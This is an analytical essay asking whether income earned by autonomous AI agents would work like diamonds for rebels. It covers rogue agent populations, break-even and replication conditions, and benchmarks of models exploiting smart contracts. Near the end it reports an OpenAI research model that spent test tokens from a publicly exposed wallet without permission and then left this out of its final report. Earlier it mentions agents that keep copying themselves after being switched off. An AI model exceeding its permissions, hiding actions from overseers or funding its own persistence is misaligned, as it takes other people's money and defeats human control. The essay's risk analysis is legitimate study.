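# Would money earned by autonomous AI agents work like lootable resources for rebels?

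## Rebel finance and self-funding AI agents

Rebel finance is the study of how armed groups pay for their wars. A group fighting a government has to feed its members and buy weapons, and without a foreign sponsor it has to raise the money itself. Since the 1990s, researchers on civil war have focused particularly on diamonds, gold and drugs. They call these lootable resources, meaning high-value goods that people with little capital or organization can extract and sell. Income from them has shaped how long rebel groups last, whom they recruit and how they rule the territory they hold.

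An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act over many steps, for example by browsing the web, running programs or making payments. It needs processing power, or compute, to run. Usually a company or a customer pays for that compute and can stop paying. An agent outside human control would have no such sponsor, so it would keep running only if it could buy compute or get it without paying. If online scams, cryptocurrency theft, freelance work and stolen computing power could sustain such agents as diamonds sustained rebels, decades of research on civil war might help predict how the agents would behave.

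### Diamonds in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's civil war, which lasted from 1991 to 2002, is the usual example of a war that rebels paid for with loot. The country's diamonds are largely alluvial, meaning they lie in riverbeds across large stretches of land. Snyder (2004) explains in *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* that a miner can usually dig them out by hand with only a pick, a shovel and a sieve. A smuggler can swallow a stone in an emergency. Governments can't easily fence off such a resource, whereas many run their country's oil production through a single state company.

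In 1991 the rebel Revolutionary United Front invaded Sierra Leone from Liberia. It soon seized the diamond fields, and the income financed a decade of war. The government had almost no diamond money to fight back with. In 1988 the country's official diamond exports came to $22,000, while private syndicates were exporting an estimated $250 million worth a year. The state could not pay its army, which disintegrated.

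The same diamonds had earlier helped to keep the peace in Sierra Leone, so lootable wealth does not always lead to war. Snyder describes the belief that more loot causes more war as the most common view in the research of the time, which had found a strong statistical link between lootable wealth and disorder. Siaka Stevens ruled the country from 1968 to 1985 and handed power peacefully to a chosen successor. He could not monopolize the digging, so he made a bargain with the Lebanese merchants who financed the mining gangs and sold the stones abroad. The merchants were not citizens and feared prosecution. In return for a share of their income, Stevens shielded them, sent troops against their competitors and favored them with licenses. Within five years the Lebanese share of dealing licenses rose from 15 to 78 percent.

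The bargain weakened once the merchants could afford private armies. When Stevens retired, he kept his business networks, and his successor, Joseph Momoh, inherited the office without the income. Control of the diamond money had changed, even though the resource itself was the same.

This is why researchers came to think that the type of resource matters as well as its value. Value determines how much money there is to fight over. The type largely determines who can get at it, and whether a government can take over the business, has to strike a deal or can only try to shut it down. In Burma, opium production more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, yet the largest rebel armies stopped fighting, partly because the military let them keep the drug trade. Two countries picked for their contrast are enough to disprove the rule that more loot always means more war, but they cannot establish a general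 law, and Snyder does not present control over income as a full explanation of civil war.

### What a rogue AI population is

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run, earn money and copy themselves under no human's control. Copying a model costs little because it is a large file of numbers, called weights. The main expense is the computing needed to run each copy.

Such a population can begin without a criminal or a dramatic escape. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running after the task an organization deployed them for has ended. The organization believes it has switched them off, but they continue to copy themselves and acquire compute without authorization. A scammer's agent that follows the scammer's orders may do a lot of harm, but it is a different case because a human still controls it.

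Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count an AI system as a member of the population only when it is active and can help to add further systems. Stolen weights on a disk do not count, and neither does a hacked server with no agent on it. A controlling agent and its internal helpers count as one if they act as one system. The population loses members when agents exhaust their compute budgets, lose access to resources, get caught or get shut down, and it grows only if additions outpace these losses. Because agents can run out of budget, a population can die out without anyone attacking it.

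### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out in detail what it would take for an agent to pay its own way. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without a human watching in real time.
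- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money or compute to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behavior, strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent can acquire these properties in stages, and Qu and colleagues distinguish four levels. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and compute, so cutting these off stops it.

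A Level 2 agent holds and spends its own funds and has reached break-even, the point at which expected income covers running costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

In this condition, $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and $C$ is what it spends in the same period. $C$ includes inference (running the model), outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that fails at nine jobs for each one it completes still has to pay for all ten.

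Qu and colleagues cite a report from the AI company MiniMax that one of its models costs about a dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, which is $168 for a week of continuous use. They also cite a developer who reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. These figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent made a $32 profit. Still, breaking even does not require large sums. The condition also concerns expected revenue, which is an average, so an agent that makes money on average can still run out of money in a bad week unless it holds reserves.

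A Level 2 agent remains tied to one host or one account, and whoever shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has. At Level 3 the agent can start new copies elsewhere and pass on its memory and funds. Its line survives if new copies start faster than defenders shut old ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

A Level 4 agent also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and drops the ones that fail. It could therefore keep earning money after a website changed its rules or a source of profit disappeared.

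For a population that rents its compute, the two conditions are linked, because starting a copy costs money. If each copy earns $10 a week after expenses and a new copy costs $100 to set up, the population can grow by at most 10 percent a week. It can still grow if defenders shut down 5 percent of the copies each week, but it shrinks if they shut down 15 percent. The faster defenders shut down copies, the larger the surplus the population needs to survive. A population that only breaks even can't pay for replacements, so any steady rate of takedowns will eventually eliminate it.

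The calculation is different if agents steal compute. Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model does not include money, and agents add members by breaking into other people's computers. In each round, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability $q$, a success adds $\kappa$ new members on average, and a fraction $\mu$ of the population disappears. The population grows when $\kappa q > \mu$. If a success adds two members and a tenth of the population disappears each round, the population grows only if each attempt has more than a 5 percent chance of success.

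Qu and colleagues also list the problems that remained in April 2026. Agents did badly at long paid jobs that need coordination and revision. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5 percent of the work to an acceptable standard. No comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and running costs together, so an agent could pass a test while losing money. Small early errors built up over long tasks. Agents that modified themselves often got worse at things they could already do. Experiments with agents that hold their own cryptocurrency mostly relied on one kind of income, typically from issuing joke cryptocurrencies called meme coins.

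Part of this list is out of date, since the 2.5 percent figure is from 2025 and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. The gap in measurement matters more here, because a higher score on freelance tasks does not show whether an agent would make a profit.

A self-sovereign agent becomes part of a rogue population only once no human can direct or stop it, whatever goal it started with. Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets the agent's top-level goal, such as earning steady revenue, and that the agent never rewrites it. The developer may also keep some control over the money, depending on how the agent's copies arrange their wallets.

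### Where the money could come from

Four sources of income come up most often. An agent could steal cryptocurrency from people or companies. It could deceive people into handing over money or access to their accounts. It could take income in kind by using stolen computing power, either to run itself or to produce cryptocurrency, while the machine's owner pays the bill. It could also earn money legally through freelance online work such as programming, or through publishing and trading.

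An agent that starts with legal work might later turn to illegal work. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent trying to maximize revenue may find that illegal business pays substantially better, even if its developer never intended this. They expect safety training to make this shift less likely but not impossible. The four sources are therefore best seen as options an agent could switch between as returns change, much as some rebel groups have moved from one trade to another.

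### What an analogy can carry over

No self-sustaining rogue AI population has been publicly documented as of early December 2026. The nearest event came in July, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Crawley and Tanaka describe agents that coordinated this attack to obtain rewards, which is different from paying for their own upkeep. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts such incidents by type and concludes that AI systems have already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape remains hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

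In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the abilities AI needs to replicate itself, including obtaining resources, and found no credible threat yet. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that by October 2026 stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests, and they think small self-copying models may be possible soon. But tests of copying provide little evidence about earning. For now, any account of how a rogue AI population would get and use money is a forecast by analogy.

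Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, draws the comparison with biology instead of rebels. Crawley and Tanaka also look to biology, and they show how to borrow a finding with some care. They start from the Allee effect, named after an ecologist who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone. In the strong form of the effect, a population below a certain size dies out and a larger one grows. Their argument depends on each member doing better when there are more members to cooperate with, not on any resemblance between software and fish. Agents that pool their work on a break-in might meet that condition. Crawley and Tanaka also state which assumptions could fail. For instance, the model treats the rate of losses as constant, and would need changing if larger populations got caught more often.

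A finding about rebel finance likewise applies to AI agents only if the mechanism that produced it would also operate among them. Bitcoin, like diamonds, is valuable and easy to carry across a border. But Sierra Leone's diamonds paid for a stable government in one decade and a rebellion in another, so we cannot predict the outcome from the resemblance alone. We have to identify each step that led from the resource to the result and check whether it would also happen with AI agents.

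Snyder traces two routes from the collapse of Stevens's bargain to the war, and only the first may apply to AI agents. First, the rebels gained a source of income that was open to anyone with a shovel. Something similar could happen with AI agents if crime or freelance work turns out to be as easy to enter. Second, the government lost the revenue that paid its soldiers. This has no close counterpart, because no major state pays its police out of the cryptocurrency that agents might steal or the freelance jobs they might take. Rogue agents could therefore support themselves without bankrupting the states trying to stop them.

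Findings about rebels that depend on human motives need the most caution when applied to AI agents. A recruit may join a rebel army for money and desert when the pay stops. A copy of an AI agent draws no wage, but it stops running if nobody pays for its compute and it cannot steal any.

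## What makes income lootable

Anyone with a shovel could dig for diamonds in Sierra Leone, which helped the rebels there. Diamonds are also light, valuable and hard to trace, and researchers disagree about which of these properties makes a resource lootable. The question matters for AI agents because online income may have only some of them.

### Competing definitions

Snyder defines lootable wealth as "high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry". Barriers to entry are the capital, skill, identity papers or connections that someone needs to start earning. Much of the earlier research defined a resource as lootable if it was lucrative and easy to transport. Both definitions cover diamonds in riverbeds, but only the earlier one covers diamonds buried deep in volcanic rock, because they are just as easy to smuggle but only a company with heavy machinery can reach them.

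The evidence on diamonds favors Snyder's definition. *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (Ross 2006) describes work by Lujala and colleagues, who found that diamonds near the surface were associated with more ethnic civil wars and diamonds from deep shafts with fewer. Both kinds are equally easy to carry, so ease of transport cannot explain the difference. Still, research on diamonds and war relies on few cases. Ross counts only 12 civil wars that broke out in diamond-producing states between 1960 and 1999.

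In a chapter of *The Political Economy of Armed Conflict* (2003), edited by Ballentine and Sherman, Ross defines a resource as lootable if individuals or small teams of unskilled workers can extract it and carry it away. He also considers whether a resource is legal to trade and whether it is obstructable, meaning that a small armed group can easily block its transport.

Whether a resource is legal affects who benefits from it. Snyder points out that no government can officially run a cocaine trade, so illegality keeps the state out of a business that rebels can enter. Legal goods tend to favor the government, because buyers usually pay a recognized authority more than they pay rebels.

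Le Billon, in *The Geography of "Resource Wars"*, classifies resources by where they lie. Point resources, such as oil fields and deep mines, occupy small areas and need a lot of capital but few workers. Diffuse resources, such as riverbed gems, timber and crops, cover large areas and can employ many people. A resource is proximate if it lies close to the center of power, and distant if it lies in a remote border region or among people the government excludes.

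Le Billon argues that each combination tends to favor a different kind of conflict. Rebels who want the income from a point resource near the capital, such as oil, have reason to attempt a coup, since oil companies deal only with a recognized government. A distant point resource encourages secession. Diffuse resources near the capital, such as farmland, are more often associated with peasant rebellion, and distant ones with warlordism, in which an armed group runs a mining or logging area for profit.

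The definitions of lootability conflict over onshore oil. Le Billon (2009), in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, defines lootability more broadly, as the ease with which a rebel group can get revenue from a resource by producing it, stealing it or extorting its producers. Rebels can rarely drill for oil, but they can easily extort money from a company with a pipeline to protect, so Le Billon lists onshore oil as lootable. Ross classifies it as obstructable but not lootable, because a few unskilled people cannot run an oil field.

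Ross's narrower definition is more useful for AI agents because it separates producing an income from threatening somebody else's. Obstructability is about rebels blocking other people's resources, usually ones the state depends on, and charging to leave them alone. An agent that locked a company's files and demanded payment would be doing something similar. The opposite is interdiction, in which a state or company stops someone from earning, moving or spending income, as when a cryptocurrency company freezes an agent's funds.

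### Four tests

The definitions suggest four tests that also make sense for online income. Barriers to entry cover what a newcomer must have at the start. Portability is how easily the holder can move value from where they take it to where they spend it. Labor needs are the number of workers it takes to produce a given income, and the skill they must have. Vulnerability to interdiction is the share of the income that a state or company can stop. For a small group with no state behind it, five well-known resources compare as follows:

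| Resource | Barriers to entry | Portability | Labor needs | Vulnerability to interdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alluvial diamonds | Low | Very high | Many unskilled diggers | Low once the stones leave the mine |
| Gold from riverbeds | Low | High | Many unskilled diggers | Low once the gold leaves the mine |
| Coltan | Low | Low | Many unskilled diggers | Higher, because loads are bulky |
| Opium | Fairly low, but takes land and a growing season | High after refining | Many farm workers | High in the field, lower afterward |
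| Offshore oil | Very high | Low without tankers | Few workers, mostly skilled | High for anyone except a recognized government |

People in eastern Congo dig by hand for gold and coltan, an ore of the metal tantalum, which is used in electronics. Offshore oil requires platforms and what Basedau and Wegenast call "sophisticated technical know-how" in *Oil and Diamonds as Causes of Civil War in sub-Saharan Africa*.

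Barriers can also differ between stages of the same business. A digger in Sierra Leone could start with hand tools, but selling diamonds abroad required credit and foreign buyers, which the Lebanese dealers had. An AI agent could likewise take money easily but have difficulty turning it into something it can spend.

For physical goods, price per kilogram is a rough measure of portability. At Le Billon's approximate prices for producing countries in the 1990s, $100,000 worth of the most valuable diamonds weighed 200 grams. The same value in narcotics weighed 17 to 20 kilograms, and in crude oil more than 800 tonnes. Raw opium is bulkier than the narcotics in this comparison, which is one reason to refine it into heroin near the fields. Le Billon puts all alluvial gems and minerals in one category, but coltan is worth far less per kilogram than gold and is harder to hide, which affected how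 armed groups in eastern Congo taxed the two.

Bulk is less of an obstacle to smuggling when officials cooperate. In the 1990s, smugglers moved vast quantities of oil out of Iraq and logs out of Cambodia with help from authorities on both sides of the border.

A resource that needs many workers makes an armed group depend on them. Le Billon argues that a group can force people to work for a short time but struggles to keep control of a large workforce spread over a wide area. The FARC, a Colombian rebel army, protected peasants' land and guaranteed them minimum prices for coca, the crop used to make cocaine.

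Interdiction can happen at the source, in transit or at the point of sale, and the best point depends on the resource. Poppies grow in open fields, so a government can find and destroy them. Diamonds are hard to stop at a border, but soldiers can occupy a mine. Outside forces took control of the production areas in all four military interventions over alluvial minerals that Le Billon examined, though he calls these assessments tentative. Buyers could not easily tell where a diamond came from, which delayed effective United Nations sanctions until governments and the industry reformed the trade and set up the Kimberley Process to certify the origin of rough stones.

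A resource can fail these tests and still contribute to war. Basedau and Wegenast find that oil is the resource most consistently linked to the outbreak of civil war, though recent studies have cast doubt on even that link. One proposed explanation is that oil money weakens state institutions. The four tests therefore help show whether a small group could fund itself from a resource, but they do not predict whether a war will start.

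### Easy to move, hard to hide

Diamonds are usually both portable and concealable because they are small. Drugs are a partial exception because they may be easier to hide in transport than in production. Snyder contrasts poppy fields, which are fairly easy to detect, with methamphetamine, which people make in small hidden laboratories. Heroin, however, is easy to hide once refined.

Cryptocurrency separates the two properties much more sharply. Its holder can send a million dollars to another continent within minutes, usually for a small fee. But most networks record each transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that lists addresses instead of names. Investigators can still follow stolen coins from one address to the next until they reach a business that knows its customers' identities, such as an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for dollars. Some cryptocurrencies hide the details of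 transfers, but fewer businesses accept them.

Most cryptocurrencies record transfers automatically, whereas governments had to create a paper trail for diamonds. Investigators can lose track of a smuggled diamond's origin once a dealer mixes it with legal stones, but they can return to the record of stolen coins' movements years later with better tools. Holders of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, also risk having their balances frozen, as the issuing company can often do this.

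An agent that steals cryptocurrency may therefore be unable to spend some of it. Suppose an agent steals $1,000. The issuer freezes $300, and a buyer pays only half the value of the remaining $700 because it is traceable. The agent now has $350, enough for about two weeks at the running cost of $168 a week in Qu and colleagues' example. The freeze and discount figures are invented, but any estimate of whether an agent can break even should count only money it can spend.

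### Rent and wages

Lootable wealth is mainly valuable because it brings in far more than it costs to produce. Economists call this extra income rent, which in this sense has nothing to do with housing:

$$\text{rent} = \text{income} - \text{cost of production}$$

Rent is the sale price minus the cost of production, which includes ordinary pay for the workers. If a diamond sells for $1,000 and costs $100 to dig up, the rent is $900. Ross uses this measure for oil, gas and coal, and counts a country as petroleum-rich if these fuels yield at least $100 in rent per person.

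The people who do the work often receive little of the rent. In Sierra Leone, miners handed their diamonds to Lebanese dealers in return for food, equipment and credit, so Siaka Stevens bargained with the dealers rather than the miners. An armed group that seizes a business like the dealers' can collect the rent even if the miners dig no faster.

When a resource pays mostly wages, a higher price can make conflict less likely. Le Billon cites research by Dube and Vargas that found this effect in Colombia, where coffee farming employs many people. Higher coffee prices increased the temptation to seize coffee income, but they also made farm work more attractive than joining a rebellion, and this second effect was larger.

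An AI agent that only covers its running costs is earning the equivalent of a wage. Suppose another agent charges $20 for a job that costs $2 in compute. It earns $18 in rent, but others with a similar model can offer the same job for $15, then $10, and this competition pushes the price toward $2. Freelance work could therefore be easy to enter and still produce little rent once enough agents do it.

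Theft does not always produce rent, because the thief also pays for failed attempts. If one attempt in 500 brings in $5,000 and the rest bring in nothing, the average attempt earns $10. If each attempt costs $12, the agent loses an average of $2 per attempt, even though each success looks very profitable.

A population of AI agents that pays for its own compute needs rent, meaning income beyond its running costs, to replace copies lost to takedowns, because a wage covers only the cost of keeping the existing copies running.

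### What replaces territory

Rent attracts competitors, but the holder of a mine can try to keep them out because the mine is in a fixed place. A mining company cannot move a deposit away from a war the way a factory owner can move production. Le Billon explains that companies tend to stay and pay whoever is in power, with payments ranging from a few dollars at a checkpoint to millions for a concession.

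Some deposits are easier to control than others. Angola's government had almost exclusive access to the country's offshore oil, which rebels could not reach. It never fully controlled the diamond fields, which were spread across a vast territory, and the rebel movement UNITA earned up to $3 billion from them during the 1990s. A resource spread over a wide area is hard for a government to guard, but it can also be hard for any one rebel group to monopolize.

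Online income usually has no deposit to hold. Several scammers can target the same person in the same week, and none can keep the others away. Anyone who finds a software flaw can try to exploit it, but the developer may fix it the next day. Economists call a resource open access when nobody can stop others from using it. Each user has a reason to take as much as possible before others do, because restraint mainly benefits competitors.

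An agent might gain temporary control in a few cases. If it is the only one that knows about a software flaw, no one else can exploit the flaw until somebody discovers it, and the developer may fix it first. An intruder on a computer may also be able to lock out other intruders. But this control depends mostly on secrecy. A rebel army can hold a mine that everyone knows about, whereas an agent can usually keep a hacked server only until the owner notices.

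The closest online equivalents to a mine or a port are services that many agents would need, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, cloud computing providers and freelance marketplaces, and companies already own these. In Le Billon's terms, the victims of online crime are a diffuse resource, while many of the services that handle money and compute resemble point resources that a government can regulate. Distance online depends less on how far a server is from the capital than on whether local authorities will act against it.

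### Labor that runs on compute

If a mine needs 200 diggers, somebody must recruit and feed 200 people and persuade them to stay. A population of AI agents could start 200 copies instead. Each copy would have the same skills as the original, so the distinction between skilled and unskilled labor would matter less than it does when people run an oil platform or mine a riverbed. But every copy would need compute, which the population would have to buy or steal.

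For AI agents, then, the labor test depends on how much compute and human help they need to earn a dollar. Suppose compute costs $1 an hour, an attempt takes 40 hours and one attempt in five succeeds. Each success then takes 200 hours on average and costs $200 in compute. If the agent also pays someone $100 per success for a step it cannot do itself, it must earn more than $300 per success to make a profit. Stealing the compute would save the $200, but the agent would still need the person and the $100 to pay them.

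AI agents might still need people to pass identity checks, withdraw cash or work on physical machines. Like rebels' workers, these helpers could ask for more money, quit or go to the police. One helper for every thousand copies of an agent might be manageable, but a business that needed a new person for every payment could grow only as fast as it found people willing to help.

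## Cryptocurrency theft

Thieves take cryptocurrency in two main ways, which differ in how much human help they need. The first is to exploit a mistake in a smart contract, a program that holds funds on a blockchain and pays them out by fixed rules. No employee approves each payment, so someone who finds a mistake may be able to withdraw other people's money. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, put the value held in such programs at more than $111 billion. The second way is to break into a wallet, an account its owner controls with a secret key, which requires stealing the key or getting someone who holds it to approve a payment.

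Wallet breaches currently account for most cryptocurrency losses. The security firm CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses for November 2026, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). But smart contracts may be better targets for an AI agent, because attacking them consists entirely of reading and writing code.

### How well models exploit smart contracts

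In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test from a project with the AI company Anthropic. It uses 405 smart contracts that real attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent gets the code, a private copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to attack. It passes if it gains at least 0.1 of the blockchain's main coin. Ten models, with eight tries each, together stole a simulated $550.1 million from 207 of the contracts.

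Models may have read about the older attacks during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 of these contracts, or 56 percent, and took up to $4.6 million in simulation. Leading models' simulated takings on the 2025 cases had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

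Models that exploited the same flaw could steal very different amounts. In one case GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked every pool of money with the same weakness. The amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time, and harder attacks did not yield noticeably more.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 on 12 newer cases. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release, was the only one to exploit all 12. It took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, the amount taken doubled every 0.7 months.

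The rise from $4.6 million to $35 million partly reflects targets that held more money, since the two figures come from different contracts. The doubling time is a fairer comparison because it covers models tested on the same 12 cases. But that pace can't last, because another year of it would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion, about 45 times Gervais and Zhou's figure for everything held in such contracts.

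*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later tested a wider range of cases, drawn from 541 real attacks across nine blockchains. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation from a set of 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case, or less than $500 in total. However, the researchers had picked contracts they knew to be flawed, and a thief would have to find such contracts first.

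Cryptocurrency theft has lower barriers to entry than most kinds of theft, though the tests understate the need for starting capital. Some attacks require large sums up front, and SCONE-bench gives each agent a million coins, which no newcomer would have. Thieves often borrow the money through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction or the whole transaction is cancelled. The borrower therefore needs no savings or identity papers.

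Access to a strong model is probably the larger barrier. Gervais and Zhou built A1, a system that lets a model write an attack, try it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it up to five times. With OpenAI's o3-pro, 54 percent of runs succeeded, at an average cost of $3.59. The cheapest models cost a few cents per run and succeeded 15 to 18 percent of the time. The models are from mid-2025, so the percentages are out of date, but a rogue agent running on a weak model would face the same disadvantage.

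### What a scan earns

To find out whether an agent could make a profit, Xiao and colleagues tried contracts that had no known flaws. They began with 9.4 million contracts that developers had put on one blockchain over six months in 2025. They kept 2,849 that issued actively traded tokens, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 examined each one once, again in simulation. It found two previously unknown flaws worth $3,694 together, and running the model cost $3,476:

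$$\$3{,}694 - \$3{,}476 = \$218$$

This is a margin of about 6 percent, or $109 per flaw. That $109 would pay to run one copy of an agent for about four and a half days at the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues cite. The cost covers only model use, so a small loss in exchanging the stolen tokens would have eliminated the profit.

The margin also disappears if a second agent scans the same contracts. If two equally good agents start together and each gets half of the money on average, each earns $1,847 but still pays $3,476, for a loss of $1,629. An agent that starts after the first has finished gets nothing, because the drained contracts have no money left. A scam victim, by contrast, may pay several thieves in turn.

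Other people also found and used these two flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money in one contract, an anonymous outsider took it out and returned it to its owners. A thief drained about $1,000 from the other contract four days after GPT-5 found the flaw.

Gervais and Zhou describe this race with a simple model. Let $c$ be the cost of a scan, $\rho$ the share of contracts with a flaw, and $V$ the amount a thief can take from a flawed contract. If two equal scanners compete for every flaw, each wins half the time, and a thief's expected profit per scan is

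$$\frac{\rho V}{2} - c$$

Gervais and Zhou set $c$ at $3 and assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw. The thief then breaks even when $V$ is $6,000. With $n$ equal scanners instead of two, each wins one flaw in $n$, so the break-even value becomes $nc/\rho$. The more scanners there are, the more each flaw has to be worth:

| Equal scanners | Break-even with Gervais and Zhou's figures | Break-even with Xiao and colleagues' figures |
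|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $1,738 |
| 2 | $6,000 | $3,476 |
| 10 | $30,000 | $17,380 |

The average flaw in the 2025 scan was worth $1,847, enough to support one scanner but not two. Costs have been falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude models, the text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by 70 percent. But cheaper scans help every scanner, and if the profits attract more scanners, the margin shrinks again. A population of rogue agents could at least avoid competing with itself by dividing the contracts among its copies.

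Income from this kind of theft would also be very uneven. Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million in the SCONE-bench cases after the training cutoff, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. Gervais and Zhou's results were similarly uneven. A1 reproduced 26 attacks worth $9.33 million in total, of which one accounted for $8.59 million.

Luck matters even more in a scan that finds only two flaws. Without the larger one, worth about $2,500, GPT-5 would have recovered about a third of its costs. If flaws turn up at random at the same average rate, about one in seven scans of this size would find none. Timing matters too, since the same flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract's market held more money. Unlike a single agent, a large population could even out these swings by pooling its income.

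### The people behind wallet theft

The largest thefts have not depended on flaws in smart contracts. In 2025 thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. The thieves first compromised the laptop of a developer at another company whose platform Bybit relied on, then used the developer's credentials to steal the funds (Fortune, 2026). The FBI blames the same group for taking more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on October 29, 2026. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that the first findings there also concerned an engineer's laptop.

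These thefts are much harder for a newcomer to carry out than a search for flawed contracts. The thief has to find an employee with the right access, break into that person's computer and move the money before anyone notices. An AI agent might do all of this, but it could not simply repeat the same attack on 2,849 companies for $1.22 each.

Selling stolen coins may take more people than stealing them. North Korean groups stole $2.02 billion in 2025, most of it from Bybit, and the security firm CrowdStrike concluded that they had almost certainly laundered the money. CrowdStrike did not say exactly how much of the Bybit money was laundered, but its conclusion about the year's total suggests that a patient thief can eventually launder most of what they steal.

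Thieves need businesses that will take their coins, and some large businesses have been lax about which coins they accept. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced more than $408 million from Huione, a Cambodian financial group, to customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025. Court-appointed monitors were supervising Binance at the time because it had admitted breaking laws against money laundering.

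North Korea's hackers also have a government that protects them and can wait for its money. A rogue AI population would have to find its own brokers and trust them not to keep the coins.

### Tracing and freezing

The Binance theft is the most detailed recent example of what happens to stolen coins. The tracing firm Elliptic values the loss at $6.43 billion. By November 20, three weeks after the theft, companies and authorities had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, or 44 percent, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Another $2.35 billion, or 37 percent, was still in addresses that investigators had linked to the theft. The thieves could therefore have laundered at most about $1.2 billion, or 19 percent, by then. Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned the coins into usable cash.

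How much a thief keeps depends heavily on the type of coin. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze some of the stolen money 37 minutes after it arrived on the Ethereum blockchain. Circle, another issuer, froze $823 million before the thieves could exchange any of it. By spring 2026 Tether had frozen more than $4.4 billion in all, according to Binance. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether this way, because no company issues them.

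Freezing money doesn't return it to the victim. One independent investigator estimated that only about $32 million of the Binance money, or 0.5 percent, had been recovered, and it was still locked.

Thieves try to make stolen coins hard to trace by moving them quickly between many addresses and blockchains. Global Ledger (2026) reports that in 2025 about half of all stolen cryptocurrency passed through bridges, services that transfer value from one blockchain to another. The Binance money had gone through more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions by November 20. Software can move coins this way, but according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026), Elliptic's first report found no evidence that AI agents were making the decisions.

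According to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (Condon, 2026), Ari Redbord of the tracing firm TRM Labs expects the thieves to split the money and send it through smaller exchanges over several months. He also points out that investigators can follow the coins in real time, which gives exchanges a chance to refuse them.

A different problem with tokens stolen from small projects is that few people want to buy them. In *Fusionist exploited for $1.87 million*, White describes a thief who created about 10 quadrillion of a game company's tokens. Selling them brought in about $1 million but drove the price down to a fraction of a cent, whereas a diamond smuggler can sell one stone without affecting the world price. Exchanges can also stop accepting a stolen token. White reports in *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* that two South Korean exchanges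 suspended deposits and withdrawals of another token after a theft of about $990,000.

Unlike North Korea, an AI agent needs compute rather than cash, and some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency, so it might avoid banks altogether. It could also support itself with thefts of a few thousand dollars, which are unlikely to attract the effort that went into tracing $6.43 billion. But it has to pay for its compute continuously. The Binance thieves left 18,270 bitcoins untouched for at least three weeks, and an agent without savings could not wait that long.

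### OpenAI's test wallet incident

An AI model has already spent cryptocurrency that it had no permission to use. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. Users pay fees to run code there, using test tokens with little real value. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

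The model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it wrote a program to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were publicly known, and found one with enough tokens. In its logged reasoning, it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then paid the fees, finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs.

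The incident is evidence that a model can look for money on its own when a task requires it, without anyone asking it to steal. The spending went unnoticed for three months, even though every transfer was on a public ledger and the company held the model's logs.

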